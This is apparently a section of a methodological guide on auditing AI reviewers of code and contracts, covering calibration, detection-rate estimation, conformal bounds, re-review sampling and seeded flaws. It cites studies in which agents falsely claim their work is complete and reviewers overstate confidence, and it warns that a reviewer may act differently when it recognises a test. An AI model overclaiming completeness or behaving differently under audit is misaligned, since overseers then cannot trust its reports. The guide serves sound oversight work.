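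The wording of a tool's output also affects completeness claims. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found that agents falsely claimed completeness in 62% of answers when a tool described its results misleadingly, and in none when the description was clear. The graders accepted "found 20" as a description of a search, but not as a total for the whole archive. A reviewer should likewise report finding 12 flaws without implying that there are only 12.

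### A weak report and a sound one

Suppose a reviewer examines a billing service with 200 files. A weak report might read:

> I carefully reviewed the whole billing service and found 12 problems. Once you fix them, the code is ready for release.

A sound report on the same review would be longer:

> The reviewer opened 188 of the 200 files and read 91% of the lines in them. The 12 unopened files are all in the reporting folder. It looked for wrong calculations, missing permission checks and leaks of customer data. It did not look for missing features or slow code. It found 12 flaws, and a developer confirmed them all. In last month's test on 50 known bugs of these kinds, the same model, prompt and tools found 36, or 72% (95% interval 58% to 83%). At that rate, about five more flaws of these kinds remain in the files it opened, with a range of three to nine based on the interval. There is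 no estimate for the unopened files.

The last estimate comes from dividing 12 by the detection rate, so it holds only if the test bugs resemble the ones in the billing service. A team with several independent reviews could add an estimate based on how much their findings overlap.

If the reviewer finds nothing, the report should instead give the chance that the artifact is flawed anyway. For this reviewer, that chance was about 3% when one artifact in ten had a flaw. If the team doesn't know how common flaws are, the report should say "no flaws found" and give the detection rate. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using agents in economic theory, makes the same distinction about proofs, where a verifier that fails to break a claim has only failed to refute it in the attempts it made.

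### What 90% confidence should mean

Some teams may want the reviewer to give a probability that it missed nothing serious. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the reviewer is right. For example, nine in ten reviews given a probability of 90% should have missed nothing serious.

A team can test this in four steps:

1. Define a serious flaw in advance, for example one that would send a customer the wrong bill.
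2. At the end of each review, have the reviewer state the probability that it missed no serious flaw.
3. Use known flaws, or a much deeper second review, to find out whether it did miss one.
4. Group the reviews by stated confidence, and compare that confidence with the share that missed nothing serious.

The test artifacts should contain serious flaws about as often as ordinary work does. A reviewer can't miss a flaw in a sound artifact, so a test with too many flawed artifacts will make the reviewer look overconfident.

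The invented results below are for 200 reviews.

| Stated confidence | Reviews | Missed nothing serious | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

When this reviewer was 90% confident, it was right 72% of the time. The 95% interval for that share is 62% to 80%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual share, weighted by the number of reviews in each group:

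0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12

The Brier score instead averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the review missed nothing serious and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. This reviewer scores 0.242, but would have scored 0.230 by stating 64% confidence every time, since 64% of the reviews missed nothing serious.

That constant forecast would also be perfectly calibrated, but it could never help anyone choose which reviews to double-check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses this example to explain why calibration is not enough. To be useful, confidence must also be higher for good reviews than for bad ones. This is commonly measured by the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good review has higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better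 than chance, and 1 is perfect. The reviewer in the table scores 0.60.

Replacing its stated confidence with the actual shares (72%, 60% and 50%) would correct the calibration. The Brier score would improve to 0.223, only slightly better than the constant forecast, and the AUROC would stay at 0.60.

A low calibration error can therefore be a poor reason to trust a model. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models for proofs in theoretical computer science and for their confidence in each proof. Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, far lower than GPT-5.5's, but a verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. The model could get this result by giving every proof very low confidence, even if it couldn't tell which proofs were right.

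An average can also hide high-confidence errors. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) points out that standard calibration measures cover the whole range of confidence, although mistakes at high confidence are especially harmful in work on code. A team that skips human review above 90% confidence should report results above that threshold separately.

### How an incomplete answer key flatters a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 artifacts and states 90% confidence each time that it missed nothing serious. Thirty of the artifacts contain one serious flaw each, and the reviewer misses 20 of those flaws, so only 80 of the reviews missed nothing serious. But the answer key lists only 15 of the 30 flaws, and the reviewer missed ten of those 15. The calibration table will therefore show that 90 of the 100 reviews missed nothing, and the reviewer will look perfectly calibrated.

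Real answer keys can be this incomplete. Paina and colleagues built a key of 2,457 bugs from maintainers' fixes. From the rate of fixes, they estimated that within five years people would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs already in the code. The key therefore held less than half of the bugs they expected people to fix. Seeding flaws doesn't solve the problem, because the artifact may also contain flaws that nobody planted, as Song acknowledges.

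Pooling reviewers' findings can fill some of the gaps, but it can't reveal flaws that every reviewer misses. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) lists 136 curated issues in 50 code changes and groups similar comments from the review tools it tests. Many of the largest groups described real bugs, including a style sheet error that ten tools reported. People should check such findings before the team scores anyone's confidence.

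Wrong entries in the key have the opposite effect and make a good reviewer look overconfident. Paina and colleagues' automatic audit rejected 8.5% of their entries. A manual check of 100 entries rejected 12, and the automatic audit had rejected only six of those. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), correcting mistakes in the answer key and the scoring raised two models' measured accuracy by three and four points and made them look much better calibrated. The two kinds of error may partly cancel out, but a team can't assume they do.

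### Whether stated confidence predicts misses

Nobody appears to have published a test that asked reviewers how likely they were to have missed a serious flaw and then checked their estimates. The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which agents reviewed proposed solutions to 100 software tasks and estimated the chance that each was correct. In one version of the test, the agents had instructions to look for bugs first.

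| Reviewer | Average confidence | Solutions that were correct | AUROC | AUROC when looking for bugs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three reviewers were far too confident, and their confidence hardly separated good solutions from bad ones. Prompting them to look for bugs first made them less overconfident. In one case, a reviewer gave a plausible one-line change 85% confidence. When prompted to look for bugs first, it found that a later step would still drop the new field, and its confidence fell to 25%.

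For GPT-5.2 Codex, the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad solutions. Kaddour and colleagues cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 by rescaling the original estimates. But rescaling can't improve the ranking, so the estimates remained a poor guide to which solutions had failed. The bug-finding prompt may have improved the ranking for the other two models, although those differences could be due to chance.

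These models are about a year old, but newer ones also approve a lot of faulty code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes that had passed a benchmark's usual tests. Stricter tests and a recheck of the labels identified 55 as wrong. Every model accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes, even at high effort.

Across all three models and three effort settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected correct ones in 27 of 315, so they accepted 91% of correct changes. An approval multiplied the odds that a change was wrong by the ratio of these acceptance rates, 0.59 / 0.91, or about 0.64. If one change in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for similar changes, approval lowers the chance of an error only from 17% to 11%. The real figure after approval may be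 lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the task descriptions may not have required what the stricter tests checked.

Reading more of a document can raise a model's confidence without removing its errors. In *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), models rating scientific papers were 50% to 100% confident when they saw only the abstract. With the full text, their confidence was nearly always above 70%, regardless of how far their ratings were from human ratings.

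A model's confidence also gives little warning that it lacks a document it needs. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested a model on questions whose answers depended on a definition it had not received. On contract questions, its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.64, but separated them well once the model had the definition. A model reviewing a contract could therefore be confidently wrong about a clause because nobody attached the schedule that defines its terms.

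Some signals indicate a model's reliability better than asking it how confident it is. *VERDI* (2026) estimates how reliable a model judge's verdict is from the judge's written reasoning. In its tests, sending the least certain 17% to 23% of verdicts for another check would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. The method worked less well on a fact-checking test, where 59% of the errors came with consistent reasoning. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), the share of a model's claims that passed an outside check was better calibrated than the model's own confidence.

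*The End of Code Review* proposes replacing human review with agents, with people stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or the risk is high. It also calls for AI reviewers to learn to abstain and to give confidence that matches their accuracy. Until they can, sending people only the uncertain reviews will leave many misses among the confident ones. A team should test its own reviewer's confidence before using it to decide which reviews people check, because models differ. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) found that confidence was informative for some models but failed basic checks for others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

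### Guaranteeing a bound on the miss rate

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that can keep the average miss rate below a chosen limit. It requires a reviewer that scores every suspected flaw and reports those above a threshold. The method uses known flaws to find the highest threshold that still meets the limit.

Suppose a team has n artifacts with one known flaw each. For each possible threshold, it counts the misses. It then chooses the highest threshold for which:

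(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The added 1 counts the next flaw as a miss, the worst case. With 99 known flaws and a limit of 10%, the threshold can allow up to nine misses. *CARE* (2026) applies the method to medical summaries and states the general result. If an artifact can contain several flaws, the team adds up the share missed in each artifact instead of counting misses.

The lowest miss rate a team can guarantee as a limit depends on the reviewer and the size of the test. If the reviewer missed 14 of 50 known bugs even at its lowest threshold, the lowest limit the team could guarantee is 15 / 51, or 29%. Even a reviewer that misses nothing must be tested on at least 99 known flaws to guarantee a limit of 1%.

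The method also depends on several assumptions:

- **New flaws must resemble the known ones.** Formally, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. A threshold set on seeded flaws gives no guarantee for real flaws that are harder to find.
- **A lower threshold must never cause more misses.** A limit on the number of findings can break this rule, because extra suspicions may push a real flaw off the list.
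- **The guarantee is an average.** It does not promise a low miss rate for every artifact or every kind of flaw, and it puts no limit on false alarms.

*CRC-Screen* (2026) uses the method to limit how many dangerous sequences a DNA screening system misses, and its results show how much the first assumption matters. When the test sequences came from biological families absent from the calibration data, the allowance for this difference was the largest source of slack in the guarantee.

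A related approach limits the error rate among the outputs a system releases by withholding some of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how many it must withhold. If 24% of outputs are wrong and the limit is 10%, the system must withhold at least (24 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 15.6%, even if it withholds only wrong ones. The same calculation applies to clean reports that a team wants to accept without a human check. If the confidence scores barely beat chance, the team would have to send far more than this minimum to people.

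Kotte tested the approach with six open models on tasks such as data extraction and question answering. At strict limits on the error rate, the best of three methods could give a guarantee in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, data, score and limit. When Kotte applied a fixed threshold to a new dataset on which the model's error rate was above the limit, the error rate among released outputs also exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A bound on the miss rate therefore needs regular checks against current work.

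### Re-reviewing a sample of clean reports

The most direct check is to choose clean reports at random and review those artifacts again, more thoroughly. If the second review finds no flaws in n artifacts, the upper 95% limit for the false omission rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 / n

For 300 clean reports, the limit is about 1%, provided the second review misses nothing. If the second review finds only 80% of the flaws that the first missed, the limit rises to about 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8). To get back to 1%, the team would have to re-review 375 clean reports.

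| Clean reports re-reviewed with no flaws found | Second review finds all missed flaws | Finds 80% | Finds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The relevant detection rate is the second reviewer's rate on flaws that the first reviewer missed, which may be much lower than the second reviewer's overall rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this rate directly, because a verifier can have good overall accuracy and still accept most errors.

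Evidence is mixed on whether a second model makes different errors from the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined grading errors that one model had made with high confidence. Other models repeated them in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected by chance. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The errors in the first study were selected for high confidence, and confident errors are also the most likely to produce a clean report.

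A team can measure the second review's detection rate during the audit by mixing in artifacts with known flaws that the first reviewer missed. This also keeps human auditors from expecting every artifact to be sound. The second review should have something the first lacked, such as the ability to run the code, the client's requirements or an expert's time.

Lawyers have long used similar samples in lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over its relevant documents and software often helps to discard the rest. They sample the discarded documents to estimate elusion, the share that were relevant after all. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and the field developed "an odd fixation" on that number.

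A margin of error of two percentage points can be large when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others, and a sample of 2,399 discarded documents contains 12 relevant ones. The search probably missed about 500 relevant documents, so its detection rate is about 67%. But the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 290 to 870, which means a detection rate between 53% and 78%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of this size may identify a major failure but can't guarantee success. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) adds that a small sample with no relevant documents can wrongly suggest that the search found everything.

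A random audit of clean reports can miss every wrong one. Suppose a reviewer with a 28% miss rate and a 10% false-alarm rate examines 10,000 artifacts, 1% of them flawed, so that 28 of its 8,938 clean reports are wrong. An audit of 300 randomly chosen clean reports would find none of the 28 about 39% of the time, even if the second review made no mistakes. When flaws are this rare, the team also needs to plant known flaws to learn the miss rate.

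### Seeding flaws into live work

Live seeding measures the detection rate under ordinary conditions. Airport security uses a version of this method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. The threat exists only in the image. A seeded flaw in code or a contract is real until someone removes it, so the team needs firmer precautions:

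1. Put the flaw in a copy of a real artifact, and send the copy through the normal review service.
2. Block the copy from release. For code, use a branch that nobody can merge. For a contract, use a folder from which nobody can send documents to the client.
3. Hide the original from the reviewer.
4. If people also review the copy, tell them about the flaw as soon as they finish.
5. Delete the copy after scoring, and have a program search every release for the seeded flaws. If it finds one, it should stop the release.

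The copy should have an ordinary name and description, because a reviewer that can recognize a test may behave differently. Smyth and colleagues also checked each planted flaw before using it. A model that saw only the relevant files had to report the flaw, then stop reporting it after a repair. This check catches planted flaws that are impossible to find or that reviewers would report even when the flaw is absent.

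**Someone outside the team that builds or tunes the reviewer should hold the answer key.** If the reviewer comes from a vendor, the customer should hold it. The key must be stored where the reviewer can't find it and the vendor can't train on it. Smyth and colleagues offer their files and list of flaws only to approved researchers who agree not to redistribute them or train models on them. If the developers see which flaws the reviewer missed and change the prompt to catch them, those flaws should be replaced before the next audit.

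A team needs a fairly large number of seeded flaws to detect a change in the detection rate. For an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 72% to 58%, it needs about 180 seeded flaws before the change and 180 after it. Old escapes make good seeds because they are real flaws that got past a review, but a set made only of escapes will understate the overall detection rate.

### Counting escapes

The team should also record every serious escape. Breast-screening programs do this with interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening but before the next one is due. Radiologists can then look again at the earlier images to judge whether the cancer was visible.

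For each flaw that escaped review, the team should find the artifact that introduced it and record which version of the reviewer examined that artifact, whether the report was clean, and whether the flaw appears in the log or the discarded findings. The record will show whether the reviewer never read the relevant part, read it without noticing the flaw, or noticed the flaw and left it out.

Recent escape counts are too low because many flaws take years to surface. Paina and colleagues estimate that only 42% to 47% of the bugs that people would fix within five years came to light in the first 18 months. Suppose a reviewer caught 72 flaws in one month's changes, and 20 escapes came to light over the next 18 months. The detection rate appears to be 72 / 92, or 78%. If those 20 are 45% of the escapes that will eventually appear, there will be about 44 escapes in total, and the detection rate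 will be 72 / 116, or 62%.

To compare two versions of a reviewer fairly, a team should count escapes over the same period after each review, such as the first 90 days, and allow for changes in the amount and difficulty of the work. Escapes may drop only because fewer people are using the product or reporting problems.

### Repeating the audit after a change

An audit result, like any measured detection rate, no longer holds once the model, prompt, tools or settings change. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. The company that hosts a model may also matter. Smyth and colleagues ran the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash through two hosts, and it missed 61% of the planted flaws on one and 42% on the other.

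After any such change, the team should first run the old and new versions on the same private set of known flaws and sound artifacts, which is quicker than waiting for live results and gives a fairer comparison. It should then start new counts for clean reports, seeded flaws and escapes, and rebuild the calibration table if it uses stated confidence. Yang and colleagues also recommend monitoring review quality as models evolve. Because a vendor can update a model without changing its name, the team should also run a small fixed test regularly. Every completeness claim should include the date of the last audit and the version it covered. The team should leave the detection rate out of new reports until it has tested the new version.
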